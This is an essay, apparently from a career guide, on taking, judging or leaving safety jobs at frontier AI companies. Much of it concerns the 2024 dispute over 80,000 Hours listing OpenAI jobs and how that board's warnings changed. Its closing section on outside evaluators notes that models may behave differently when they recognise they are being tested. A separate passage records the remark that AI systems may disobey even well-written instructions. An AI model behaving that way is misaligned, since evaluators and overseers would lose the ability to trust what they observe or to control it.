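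| What will I work on first, and who can move me? | "Tests for sabotage, for at least six months. My manager can move people and did so once last year." | "You'll find where you can add the most value." |
| Which recent project helped safety but not the product? | "We spent four months checking an old result, and it turned out to be wrong." | "Safety and good products are the same thing." |
| What would your second choice do differently? | "They are just as good at research but have less experience of persuading engineers." | "Nobody else could do this job." |
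| May I read the agreement you ask people to sign when they leave? | "Yes, I'll send it today." | "Legal will deal with that if you ever leave." |

A good answer makes a claim that could turn out to be false, and many of the good answers above include bad news. A manager who lost two disagreements may still run a better team than one who claims never to have lost, because a team that never loses may be asking for little.

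Some honest managers cannot give exact figures, but they can often give a rough share, describe an old case without naming the model, or let the candidate speak to a colleague outside the team who works with it. If a manager says everything is confidential, the candidate has learned very little about the job's influence and should assume it is about as low as in most safety jobs.

Asking two people the same question separately also helps. If the hiring manager says the team got most of the computing power it wanted, but a junior researcher describes waiting weeks for chips, the candidate can ask both of them about a particular project. They may be describing different months, or the manager may not know how long the junior staff wait.

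The questions about computing power, the first project and who can reassign the new hire matter most for someone taking the job for the direct work. Someone taking it to influence the company needs good answers about past decisions, rejected proposals and the second-choice candidate.

Before accepting, the candidate can email the manager a short list of the main promises and ask for corrections. The email probably won't bind the company, which can still cut a budget or dissolve a team. But it gives the manager a chance to withdraw an exaggeration and the employee a dated record to reread after six months, before agreeing to interview anyone else for the team.

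## Judging a job board that lists these roles: the 80,000 Hours case

80,000 Hours runs a free job board of vacancies it considers promising, including safety jobs at frontier AI companies. A listing there also promotes the job, and candidates may trust it more than the company's own pitch because 80,000 Hours isn't the one hiring. They therefore need to know whether 80,000 Hours is claiming that the work is useful, that a new employee could change the company, or only that the job would be good for their career.

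Critics have long argued that the job board sends people worried about AI to companies that make it more dangerous. The dispute peaked on July 3, 2024, when Raymond Arnold, writing as Raemon, posted *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum. Conor Barnes, the head of the job board, defended the OpenAI listings without claiming that the people who took those jobs would have any influence.

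### Early complaints

Yonatan Cale, a member of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good), assumed that the board was a list of high-impact jobs, then learned that 80,000 Hours listed some jobs mainly for career capital and that users could not tell which. In a Twitter poll about this, 55% of the 140 votes came from people who had not known and thought it important, and the other three answers got about 15% each. If the four answers covered every combination of knowing or not and caring or not, roughly 70% of voters had not known. The voters chose to answer a question that read like a complaint, so they may not have been typical users, but many of them probably knew 80,000 Hours better than a newcomer would.

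Cale's second objection was about influence. In its FAQ, 80,000 Hours said it might list a job at a harmful organisation because someone could improve the organisation from the inside. Cale pointed out that many users find the board through search engines and marketing, and are not the people anyone would pick for that task. 80,000 Hours also didn't tell them in the listing that this was why it had included the job. Someone could take the job and just help the organisation do what it was already doing.

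Staff replied that they could not sensibly score career capital and direct impact separately, because every job offers some of both. They planned to highlight the organisations they recommended most, explain their reasons more clearly and link to public discussion of each employer. In September 2023, Cale added a note saying that the changes had mostly resolved the criticism.

Another critic, Remmelt Ellen, emailed 80,000 Hours staff in May 2023 about the OpenAI and Anthropic jobs on the board. Several had little to do with safety, including an IT support engineer and a software engineer at OpenAI, and a product manager and a "prompt engineer and librarian" at Anthropic. At the top of the board, 80,000 Hours described its jobs as "handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career". Ellen thought applicants needed a warning about how the companies had behaved,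 and feared that the companies would use alignment work to look careful and attract more idealistic engineers.

80,000 Hours removed one engineering job, referred Ellen to its articles and eventually stopped replying. When Ellen went public in February 2024, it removed the prompt engineering job too. Staff also discovered that the links from the company descriptions to the career review, which contained the main warning for applicants, had been missing by accident for some weeks, and restored them.

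At that point 80,000 Hours still defended listing jobs outside safety. Benjamin Hilton, who worked there, wrote that the organization listed them mainly because a non-safety role at a frontier company could be the best career step for some readers.

Ellen's complaints had led 80,000 Hours to remove two listings in nine months, but the policy changed only after the resignations and the news about non-disparagement agreements at OpenAI in spring 2024. 80,000 Hours then cut its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work. In May it also decided to rewrite its career review, explaining that August that the past year's events had made it more concerned about these companies.

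### What Raemon asked for

Raemon wanted 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop listing any OpenAI jobs. Raemon's main reasons were OpenAI's broken promise of computing power to the Superalignment team, the non-disparagement agreements, Helen Toner's account of Sam Altman misleading the board, and what former employees had said about OpenAI's safety culture. Raemon also thought 80,000 Hours should not advertise jobs at Anthropic, but considered that case less clear.

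The request was narrower than a boycott. Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI if they arrived with an explicit plan for dealing with its culture and could tell useful safety research from work that mostly improved products. A job board does not select for those skills, but Raemon did not object to long articles on the arguments for and against working at these companies, because a reader has to think before acting on one.

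Raemon was least sure about removing security jobs, since even a company that is reckless about safety may need competent people to prevent theft of its models. Raemon admitted having no conclusive argument for removing them, but argued that OpenAI had exploited the effective altruism community and that the community should stop helping it recruit.

Raemon found it hard to name anything OpenAI could do to earn back its place on the job board. Raemon thought that announcing another team like Superalignment would be too easy to fake, but that Altman's departure would count for a lot. Raemon would be only somewhat reassured if other senior leaders admitted what had gone wrong, held Altman accountable and explained what evidence would make them change their plans for building larger models.

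### Barnes's defence

Barnes replied within two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise work on existential safety. But he saw the board as a way to show people jobs where they could do good work on an important problem or build career capital, not as an endorsement of employers. The only OpenAI jobs left on it were in information security and direct safety work, a small share of those the company advertised.

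Barnes argued for the security jobs on the grounds that even a reckless company would not want competitors to get its models, and that the world is better off if the models don't leak. He thought the other safety jobs could still be very important, and that it was good for talented people to do them. According to Raemon's post, Barnes said this held even if he expected the staff to "lack political power", to be given lower priority than work on more capable models, and to have worse opportunities than they would at other companies.

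So the defence rested on direct work. This is consistent with the career review, in which 80,000 Hours advises against taking a job mainly for influence. The many accounts of leaders ignoring safety staff do not refute the defence, because OpenAI's security engineers may still keep the model weights from being stolen even if executives reject all their recommendations about release dates.

The defence is weaker for research, because a team without political power may not get the resources it needs for direct work. A commenter, Rebecca, argued that someone who knows little about a company's internal politics could be unable to do even the basics of the job, as the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power suggested. Such a person might not gain much career capital as a researcher either, since they would spend their time learning to build alliances. Security staff are better protected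 from this problem, because leaders have commercial reasons to keep their models from competitors.

Some of the board's defenders did argue that employees could influence the company. A commenter called JackM argued that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better to have worried people in them, and that changing OpenAI from inside was difficult but "could mean everything". Raemon answered that OpenAI was good at hiring competent people and moving them into harmful work on more capable models. Raemon expected an extra person's effect to be slightly harmful, though close to neutral because someone else would probably have taken the job. Raemon guessed that only about one in 200 people in effective altruism could keep their own judgement well enough for the question to be worth discussing, and that those people would not get most of their job leads from the board.

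### When Barnes would remove a team

Raemon pressed Barnes to say what evidence would make him stop listing a job with "alignment" in its title. The exchange began with the disputed Alignment Science advertisement, but Barnes preferred to judge whole teams. He declined to give a probability that OpenAI's descriptions were misleading. He named two conditions that would count against listing a team's jobs:

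- The team publishes no relevant safety research within something like a year.
- OpenAI changes the team's stated goal so that it focuses less on safety.

Barnes deserves credit for committing to these in public, where anyone can check them. He also said he had already left out some OpenAI jobs that sounded like safety work, because he wasn't confident they were. He saw a particular risk of safety work turning into product work on the Safety Systems team, and said he might need to be stricter about that team's jobs.

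But OpenAI's Superalignment team, the most obvious recent failure, would have met both conditions while leaders were refusing its requests for computing power. The team published research within six months of its launch, and OpenAI does not appear to have weakened the team's stated goal before disbanding it. The conditions also work badly for security teams, which may have good reasons to publish nothing.

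A third condition, that the team cannot get the resources its work requires, would cover this gap. 80,000 Hours can't see a company's budget, but it could ask several of the people it advises at these companies in confidence.

Raemon also thought that Barnes was relying too heavily on OpenAI's own descriptions, when the company had already broken a written promise to a safety team. Even an honest description would not have shown whether OpenAI would support the work, since it had described the Superalignment team's purpose accurately and then failed to support the team.

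### Whether a listing is an endorsement

Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, thought the board could endorse a job without endorsing the employer, because the right person in the right job can do a lot of good even at an organisation that does great harm overall. He proposed listing a job if, on some views that the board's staff find plausible, it could be among the best opportunities for the right person.

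Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Barnes that users would not read listings this way. 80,000 Hours is known for helping people do good with their careers, and it approves of many of the organisations on its board, so a user who sees OpenAI beside them will tend to assume that it approves of OpenAI too. Cotton-Barratt accepted that people who ignore a clear explanation are partly responsible for misunderstanding it, but he held 80,000 Hours partly responsible as well because the misunderstanding was predictable.

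Cotton-Barratt also said that this view would change if a survey found that fewer than 10% of people browsing the board thought 80,000 Hours was more or less endorsing the organisations. Nobody appears to have published such a survey. The closest is Cale's poll, which suggests that people misread the board, but it asked about the mixture of impact and career capital rather than endorsement.

A commenter who broadly supported Barnes's policy worried that users who saw one OpenAI job on the board would infer that unlisted jobs there were good too. That would be a reasonable guess for most employers on the board, but Barnes had deliberately left out most OpenAI jobs.

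### Who needs a job board to find OpenAI

A commenter named Elizabeth asked Barnes to defend the listing separately from the job. OpenAI is the most publicised AI company in the world, so if someone learned only from 80,000 Hours that it hires safety researchers, she saw that as evidence that they would not contribute much to safety. Someone who already knew about the job but was hesitating might apply because the listing made it look respectable. She asked who would do good work at OpenAI and get there only because of the board.

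The replacement-hire comparison also applies to an adviser such as a job board. Suppose 100 board users apply for OpenAI safety jobs, and 90 of them would have applied anyway. The board gets no credit for those 90, however good they are. Its effect depends on the other ten, who probably know less about the company, since they needed prompting to apply.

Barnes does not appear to have described such a person. Kaufman largely conceded the point about safety research. He thought anyone suited to those jobs almost certainly knew about them already, so he did not object to dropping the listings but also saw little harm in keeping them. Elizabeth left security jobs out of the argument, since a skilled security engineer might never have thought of applying to OpenAI.

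The board may also be useful in a way that Elizabeth's question doesn't cover. A good candidate who has heard of OpenAI may not know which of its many vacancies reduce risk. If 80,000 Hours sorts the vacancies well, it saves the candidate time and may keep them out of a harmful job.

### The comparison with a rating agency

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, a firm that judges how safe it is to lend to a borrower. Many people had trusted the effective altruism community's good opinion of Sam Bankman-Fried and his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, with very harmful results. Habryka concluded that an organisation people rely on in this way must be willing to publish bad ratings, and Cotton-Barratt largely agreed.

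The comparison supports a warning better than silent removal. In its current FAQ, 80,000 Hours tells users to treat a listing as a positive signal and the absence of one as neutral, because staff cannot review every good job. Taking OpenAI off the board would therefore give it the same rating as an employer the staff had never heard of. The removal would warn people only if 80,000 Hours announced it and gave reasons.

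Habryka drafted the kind of warning a rating agency might give. In it, he compared working at OpenAI to working at a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing harm or developing less harmful products. He credited OpenAI with having several safety teams. He also reported that many people who left thought the company was not on track to handle AGI safely, had withheld promised resources from its safety teams, and had untrustworthy leaders. He advised against every job there outside security and safety. Habryka described the draft as still a bit too "edgy".

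Cotton-Barratt kept the tobacco comparison but wanted to acknowledge that thoughtful people disagree about whether to pause AI or speed it up. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, which also had jobs on the board, pointed out that the rewritten paragraph would apply equally to Anthropic. Cotton-Barratt replied that Habryka's passage about OpenAI's own record should stay.

They also disagreed about tone. Cotton-Barratt feared that if 80,000 Hours publicly told recruits to treat an employer as hostile, the employer might treat the recruits as hostile in return. That would lower H, the earlier formula's term for the chance that decision-makers hear the employee in time. Habryka thought 80,000 Hours should give its honest opinion and accept any retaliation. 80,000 Hours also doesn't recommend these jobs for their influence, so it would be odd for it to soften a warning to protect the influence of recruits.

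Others objected to OpenAI's treatment of its staff. Elizabeth thought no job board should list a company that had threatened to take back pay its employees had already earned. Kaufman called the behaviour terrible but opposed a fixed rule, since a badly paid government job can still be worth taking. Elizabeth replied that applicants can see low pay before they accept, whereas OpenAI's staff had learned about the threat only when they left.

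Few people thought that removing the listings would put pressure on OpenAI. One commenter doubted that anyone there would worry about it, and Raemon agreed that the community had no bargaining power. Raemon cared more about the effect on the community's own judgement, including the judgement of people who take a job with a misleading label and learn a distorted idea of what safety research is.

### How the warning changed

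80,000 Hours rewrote the note on OpenAI's listings twice in the five weeks after Raemon's post and had made it much harsher by March 2026.

| Version | Position on OpenAI jobs | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Early July 2024 | Not stated | Mentioned "considerations" about working at a leading AI company, and news stories about OpenAI's safety work |
| July 5, 2024 | Recommended specific positions, and not necessarily others | Mentioned the same "considerations", but no longer the news stories |
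| August 8, 2024 | Posted specific opportunities, and did not necessarily recommend others | Mentioned "concerns about doing harm" and concerns about OpenAI's HR practices |
| March 2026 | Recommended almost no jobs, but thought safety and security work could be extremely important | Expressed concern about OpenAI's record on safety and responsible development |

The first version of the note told applicants very little. One commenter thought its line about news stories gave far too positive an impression, because readers could not tell that it referred to an exodus of safety staff. Barnes agreed that the note needed to be more concrete. He said he had written it while events were still unfolding and had made a mistake by not updating it.

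The July 5 version stated what 80,000 Hours was recommending but dropped the only reference to OpenAI's safety record. The August version had a stronger link to the career review and a new sentence about HR practices that linked to a Washington Post article. Neither version mentioned that OpenAI had failed to give a safety team the resources it had promised, which was probably the most useful fact in the dispute for an applicant taking a safety research job for the direct work.

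Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind welcomed the August text but would have linked to a different article. The text linked to a Washington Post article about contract terms that discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Nanda would first warn a friend that OpenAI had been willing to threaten to take away shares its employees had already earned.

Barnes kept the notes short so that people would read them, but on July 24 one user reported that they couldn't find the warning. Elizabeth suspected that a warning could even make a job more attractive, because readers might assume that 80,000 Hours would list such a dangerous job only if it were exceptionally good.

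The August text is also an unusually clear example of how outside criticism can change an organisation. On July 5, Raemon had suggested a version that called OpenAI a "frontier" company and referred to "specific opportunities" and "other positions" there. The August text used all three phrases, and Barnes credited both the comments and internal discussions at 80,000 Hours. But he left out Raemon's most important addition, a sentence telling applicants to judge for themselves whether a job would do more good than harm. Raemon called the August text an improvement, but Barnes suspected they still disagreed about important things.

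The new career review followed at the end of August. It is less clear what prompted it, because 80,000 Hours had decided to rewrite the review before Raemon's post. It does make one change that a commenter wanted in the July discussion, moving the risk of helping to build harmful AI from second to first in the list of disadvantages.

### How 80,000 Hours chooses jobs now

80,000 Hours says in its 2026 FAQ that its staff normally spend less than a minute on the details of each vacancy when they already know the organisation and the type of job. They spend longer on unfamiliar ones and sometimes ask outside experts.

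In a minute, job board staff can see that an advertisement describes work on model security, but they cannot find out whether the team has enough computing power or who can reassign the new employee. A quick check is not necessarily careless, because staff can apply what they already know about a team to each new vacancy. That knowledge can become outdated, however, when a company reorganises, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it dissolved its Preparedness team.

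80,000 Hours now writes that "we endorse the role, not the organisation". It warns that working for a harmful organisation can change a person's values or signal support for the harm, so it suggests taking such a job only if it seems significantly better than the alternatives.

The FAQ still includes the reason Cale had objected to. 80,000 Hours writes that a job at a harmful organisation can be worth considering because the work itself does good, because it builds skills, or because it is an opportunity to improve the organisation. A user can't tell from a listing which of these reasons applies. In 2024, Barnes defended the OpenAI jobs using only the first reason, but a reader of the FAQ could reasonably conclude that 80,000 Hours expects them to help reform OpenAI.

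Barnes has ruled out some other justifications. If he considered a job harmful, he would not list it in the hope that a board user would do less harm than someone else, because he thinks that is too morally fraught to propose to a stranger. He also would not list a job if the only way to do good in it was to do it badly. He might list a job that would be harmful if the average new employee did it but beneficial if a board user did, though he could not think of an example. That exception assumes that board users understand the risks unusually well, which is doubtful for people who found the board through a search engine.

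### The shift towards AI in July 2026

In July 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* explains that the board's manager had come to think it quite plausible that AI would transform society within five years, and that work on the transition was now so urgent that experienced people would do much more good there. About 88% of users already clicked only or mostly on jobs related to transformative AI, while 8% clicked only or mostly on other jobs and 4% clicked on a balance of the two.

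The click figures suggest the change would drive away few users. They are weak evidence about what users want, because people can click only on the jobs the board shows them, and 80,000 Hours had already moved towards AI in 2025. It now links more prominently to other boards for people who want the jobs it dropped.

Shorter timelines strengthen the case for frontier company jobs by making good direct work more urgent, but weaken it by making acceleration more harmful and leaving less time to use career capital in a later job. An adviser that expects a transformation within five years should therefore rely less on career capital as a reason to join one of these companies than it did in 2023.

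80,000 Hours kept junior jobs in the other fields mainly because they teach skills that people could later use in AI work. It acknowledged that it values these jobs for a different reason than the organisations offering them do, and promised to make this clearer on the board. Barnes has defended listing jobs for career capital, arguing that the board's layout and FAQ keep the risk of misunderstanding fairly low.

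Cale disagreed, writing in a note dated August 20, 2026, that the board was misleading again. Cale didn't explain in the note what had changed, though the original complaint was about this same mixture of purposes. This is one critic's opinion, but Cale had earlier acknowledged that the problem was mostly fixed.

### Two messages about influence

80,000 Hours tells frontier company staff on a 2026 page that they have "influence that may disappear soon". It claims there are dozens of examples of current and former staff using their position to shape the future of AI, and encourages readers to talk to its advisers.

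This can be consistent with advising candidates not to join mainly for influence. Someone already inside a company has borne many of the downsides of joining, so they may as well use whatever influence they have. A person may also have too little influence to justify taking a job but enough to justify speaking up once they are there.

But the page is also for people who only "expect" to work at one of these companies, such as someone with an offer. They could see the job on the board, read in the FAQ that it may be a chance to improve the organisation, and learn from this page that insiders have rare influence. They would have to find the career review to learn that influence probably shouldn't be a big reason to accept. 80,000 Hours could fix this by repeating that advice wherever it mentions influence to people who have not yet joined.

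### Which frontier company jobs are on the board

In November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 39 open jobs at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI. It labelled all three sets as AI safety, policy and security jobs only. The IT support and product jobs that Ellen complained about in 2023 would not fit that label. One person could check all 95 jobs in about an hour and a half, at less than a minute each.

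The number of jobs has not fallen much. Ellen counted 33 at Anthropic in July 2024, a few fewer than in November 2026, although the company has grown a lot since then.

The label includes policy, which Barnes did not mention when he described the OpenAI jobs he had kept on the board in 2024. This could just be wording, but policy jobs need a different defence because work such as drafting a safety framework depends on the agreement of the company's leaders. By listing such a job, 80,000 Hours implies that whoever takes it could have at least some influence on them.

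xAI does not appear among the organisations on the board. By Shlegeris's reasoning about the first few safety staff at a careless company, a capable person might make more difference there than as one more researcher at Anthropic. But xAI may have had no suitable vacancy, and a job like that is also the hardest to recommend to a stranger.

80,000 Hours has also become much more critical of the companies it lists. On its *OpenAI* page in March 2026, it reserved its harshest language for that company. By November, it was warning about all the frontier companies on its *Anthropic* page. It said they were speeding towards AI that improves itself, which could lead to a rapid loss of control, and called this "gambling with our future". It advised people to take a safety job at one of these companies only if they were confident it would improve safety more than their other options and had checked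 their reasoning with others.

This advice covers much of what Raemon wanted in 2024, and it extends the warning to Anthropic, where Raemon had guessed that a disclaimer might make sense. But it leaves the hardest part to the candidate, who must build a confident case for a job that staff may have reviewed for less than a minute. On the same page, 80,000 Hours says it is confident in recommending safety and security jobs at Anthropic, so a reader could reasonably wonder how much of that case it has already made.

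### What an adviser can do

An adviser who runs a board like this has four main options, and can combine them.

Removing a company altogether is the surest way to avoid endorsing it by accident. This makes most sense when good candidates already know about the company and the adviser has little to add, which is roughly Elizabeth's argument about research jobs at OpenAI. The main loss would be in security roles, where the board may reach people who would not otherwise apply. An adviser who removes a company should publish the reasons, because users learn nothing from a missing listing. Removing only one team's jobs is often better, as long as the adviser checks the team's resources as well as its publications.

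A warning takes little work, since one text can cover every job at a company, and it can include facts missing from the advertisement. But people may skip it, misread it or never see it. It can also become vague when its writer tries to keep it short, as happened in the 2024 notes on OpenAI. "OpenAI promised a safety team computing power and did not deliver it" is about as long as the sentence on HR practices and would have been more useful to a researcher.

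Cotton-Barratt proposed dividing the board into two sections. One would contain only organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse, where a new employee could simply help the organisation succeed. The other, preferably under a different brand, would include any job that might do good. Kaufman would support something similar if many users turned out to be newcomers who ignored disclaimers. He would then put the jobs that need careful thought behind a "show more" button.

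With separate sections, even a casual user can see that listing a job at OpenAI is a different kind of recommendation from listing one at a charity. The adviser also has to judge each employer in public, including some it may want to stay on good terms with. Habryka liked the idea of sections but objected to leaving out good jobs just because the adviser disliked being associated with the employer. Cotton-Barratt's proposal avoids that by keeping the jobs on the board.

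The fourth option is to state the reason for each listing. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, a separate site, does a simple version of this. It gave "direct high impact on an important cause" as the route to impact for an OpenAI job modelling catastrophic risks, and both direct impact and career capital for an Anthropic job studying how AI might improve itself. A listing can carry both labels, which answers the old objection that every job offers some of each.

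Those labels are still too broad to check. "Direct high impact" doesn't tell an applicant what the work would achieve or what the adviser knows about the team. A better listing could be almost as short. This one is invented:

> We list this security engineer job for its direct work protecting model weights, because a stolen model could do great harm and the company has its own reasons to fund the team. We do not expect you to influence when models are released. Two people who work there described the team's duties and budget to us in October. We would remove the job if most of the work became product support.

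The main objection is that the explanations would take time to write. Staff could write one for each team and reuse it until something changed. With 95 jobs at three companies, that might mean a few dozen explanations.

80,000 Hours also already makes judgements about individual jobs that users see only indirectly. It gives jobs a rating and uses it to help sort them. In the "Ranked" view, a job's score is:

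(rating + 1) / (working days since publication)^1.1 × 1000

Suppose one job is rated 9 and appeared five working days ago, while another is rated 1 and appeared two working days ago. The first scores about 1,703 and the second 933, so the better-rated job comes first. The "Recent Ranked" view uses an exponent of 1.8, which changes the scores to about 552 and 574 and reverses the order. Users see the order but not why staff thought one job was so much better. If the board included the reason, applicants could notice if it did not apply to them.

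Stating why a job is listed does the most to prevent confusion over influence, because the adviser has to decide whether it recommends the job "for the direct work" or "to improve the company." If the reason is to improve the company, the adviser could then name the decision the new employee might affect, or admit that nobody knows of one. Stating the reason would not settle whether the company deserves help with recruiting, so the adviser might still need a warning or a separate section.

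80,000 Hours could test these options by randomly showing some of its users the current OpenAI listing, others a version with a stronger warning, and others a version with a stated reason. It could then ask each group whether 80,000 Hours approves of OpenAI, why it listed the job, and how much influence a new employee would have. For the first question, it could use Cotton-Barratt's threshold of 10% as a target.

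## Deciding whether to join, stay or leave

80,000 Hours expects candidates to show that a safety job at a frontier AI company would do more good than their other options. They have to weigh the good the job would do against four drawbacks: it may accelerate AI, lend the company credibility, change the candidate's own beliefs, and pay so well that it becomes hard to leave.

### The costs and the replies to them

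How much a job accelerates AI depends on the work. 80,000 Hours believes training larger models on more data does the most to bring powerful AI closer. Fine-tuning a trained model or building applications does less, although good products attract money for the next model. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, even when it speeds up the field.

One reply to the worry about accelerating AI is that a single person hardly matters. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more would add 1/6,000 to that number. The argument is stronger for safety jobs than for others, because safety staff are so few, by Olson's count, that one more person adds a much larger share to the safety work than to the acceleration. But this advantage applies only if the job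 really is safety work.

A more ambitious reply is that worried people should help a responsible company to lead. Such a company could study dangers in the newest models, warn others about them, use its own AI for safety research and lobby for good rules. It can do most of this better at the frontier, so it might do more good than harm even if it speeds up AI development. 80,000 Hours takes the argument seriously but advises candidates to look for evidence that the company has made sacrifices to act responsibly, such as spending large sums, and not to rely on what its staff believe.

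The company also has to use its lead well. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). At twice the speed, safety researchers have half as long to study each new level of ability. Anthropic could make up for that by slowing down at a critical moment, but its policy no longer commits it to pause when a less careful competitor is close behind.

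Hoffman complained that the OpenAI grant in 2017 lent OpenAI credibility, and the same complaint applies to anyone whose name reassures the public or other recruits. Employees can state publicly how far their support for the company goes, though many people will see only where they work. Employees also gain credibility from the company. The warnings from Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks after Jacob Coxon's resignation carried weight because both still worked at Anthropic.

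People tend to underestimate how much their colleagues will change their beliefs. One commenter suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true on average. A newcomer among 1,000 colleagues is especially likely to be wrong about this. 80,000 Hours replies that the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously, so an employee's views are unlikely to reverse completely. An employee who has become less worried can ask which new fact or argument changed their mind. If they can't name one, the change probably came from their colleagues' influence.

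Generous pay and shares that vest over several years can keep people in a job they no longer believe in. Planning to donate the money, the usual reply to this concern, can help charities but does not remove the conflict of interest. An Anthropic employee wrote that the company matched share donations three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half their shares, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter. An early employee's donation of $100,000 in shares could therefore bring charities $400,000, which they would not receive if the employee left before the shares vested.

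### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led the team that examined its main beliefs about AI. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models and the document that describes how they should behave. He explained his decision publicly and was unusually blunt about his doubts.

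Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future. He believes that Anthropic could play an important part in such a catastrophe, that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be able to impose this risk on everyone. He argues that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would let any of these companies try to build superintelligence.

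He joined because he thought this might be the best way for him to help, and he wanted direct evidence of whether it was. Deciding how a very capable AI should behave is partly a philosophical problem, which suits his background. He acknowledged that the work may matter less than it seems, because most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey even well-written instructions.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He feels worse about a world without it, but he admits the comparison is difficult, because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else in that world. He is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when doing so would cripple the business.

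His decision does not depend on that judgement. He argues that someone who joins a harmful organisation should by default expect to strengthen whatever it already does, but that some jobs counteract this enough to be worth doing. He cites safety researchers he knows at these companies as people who seem right to work there. This step in the argument is weak because people tend to be lenient when judging the choices of people they know.

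Another objection is that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about catastrophe. That could encourage groupthink and make outsiders reluctant to criticise the company. Carlsmith is willing to add to the problem because he thinks Anthropic is a notably better place for him to do this particular work than anywhere else.

He settled one conflict of interest before he started. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the communications staff informally updated, and if he couldn't write as he wants, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. Other candidates could copy this arrangement. It does not protect him from social pressure, which he acknowledges.

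Carlsmith left the question of shares more open. A reader asked why someone with a say over Claude's values should own shares when finding a model unsafe could lose him a fortune. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said that the shares could bias him, and also that what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world. He still planned to accept them for now, to have money for donations, his family and the freedom to change jobs. He intended to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if the shares lost value, and to give them up later if the conflict seemed worse.

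Carlsmith also saw a problem with expecting only safety staff to refuse shares. They would earn much less than colleagues who make models more capable, and some good researchers would choose that work instead. A company could avoid this by paying its safety staff the same total in cash.

Another Anthropic employee said that the value of their shares barely affected what they argued for inside the company, and that friends, status and fear of hurting people's feelings biased them much more. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Both could be right, in which case refusing shares would help but wouldn't remove the larger biases.

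### Elmore's case for quitting

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued in April 2025 that people who want to protect the world should not work at frontier AI companies at all. She called those who expect to influence the companies "deluded" and urged them to quit.

In 2016 Elmore thought it was worth trying to place safety people at OpenAI, because a few of them might shape a small company's culture. She thought this stopped being realistic around the time ChatGPT came out. By then the companies had a successful method, a very valuable product and competitors to beat. She saw no way for one newcomer to influence a company of 1,000 people with duties to investors, and expected the company to change the newcomer instead. OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams over the next two years convinced her that leaders could use such teams for their reputation and then discard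 them, and she saw signs of the same at Anthropic.

Elmore thinks the most serious harm from these jobs is that they keep people from speaking out. Some people have signed confidentiality agreements, others hope to get a job at the companies, and others defer to friends who work there. She does not expect safety research to succeed in time, so she thinks the public's moral judgement of AI development matters more. She believes that if every worried employee left, almost nothing would change at the companies, but the movement outside them would become clearer and more effective.

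If she is right about that, these employees have little reason to quit over acceleration, because the companies would move just as fast without them. The case for leaving would then depend on what they did next. A researcher could do far more good outside as an effective campaigner, but not by taking a job at a bank.

Elmore's critics replied that what insiders learn makes them more credible when they do speak. One also doubted that campaigners could win a pause, because AI is worth far more to the economy than the technologies covered by earlier nonproliferation treaties. Elmore thinks such agreements are more achievable than solving alignment. Another reader asked why the companies would pay safety staff so much if they weren't helping, and someone answered that the staff could be helping to build profitable products without making the company safer.

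Later events partly support both positions. OpenAI's executives dismissed two employees' warnings about monitoring, much as Elmore would have predicted. But Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs after their public warnings, so employment does not always silence people.

Carlsmith and Elmore both think nobody should build superintelligence with today's knowledge, and both want countries and companies to agree on limits. They disagree about whether work inside a company can help in time and whether the people doing it can still judge their employer fairly. Elmore's argument is more persuasive about jobs taken for influence than about direct work such as security.

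### Working from outside

Among government institutes, 80,000 Hours most recommends the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Both employ researchers and policy staff. They cannot match the companies' pay, so they may find a strong candidate harder to replace.

Companies have largely decided how much these institutes see. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. Neither institute appears to be able to stop a release. Their findings can still matter, and the British institute published one shortly before Anthropic paused training in August.

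Nonprofit evaluators have faced the same limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company before release, and the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

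Companies began giving evaluators more access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let assessors work inside their companies.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
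|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| What the company can redact | Sensitive information in categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
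| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic decides what fits the categories | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to use what staff say | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

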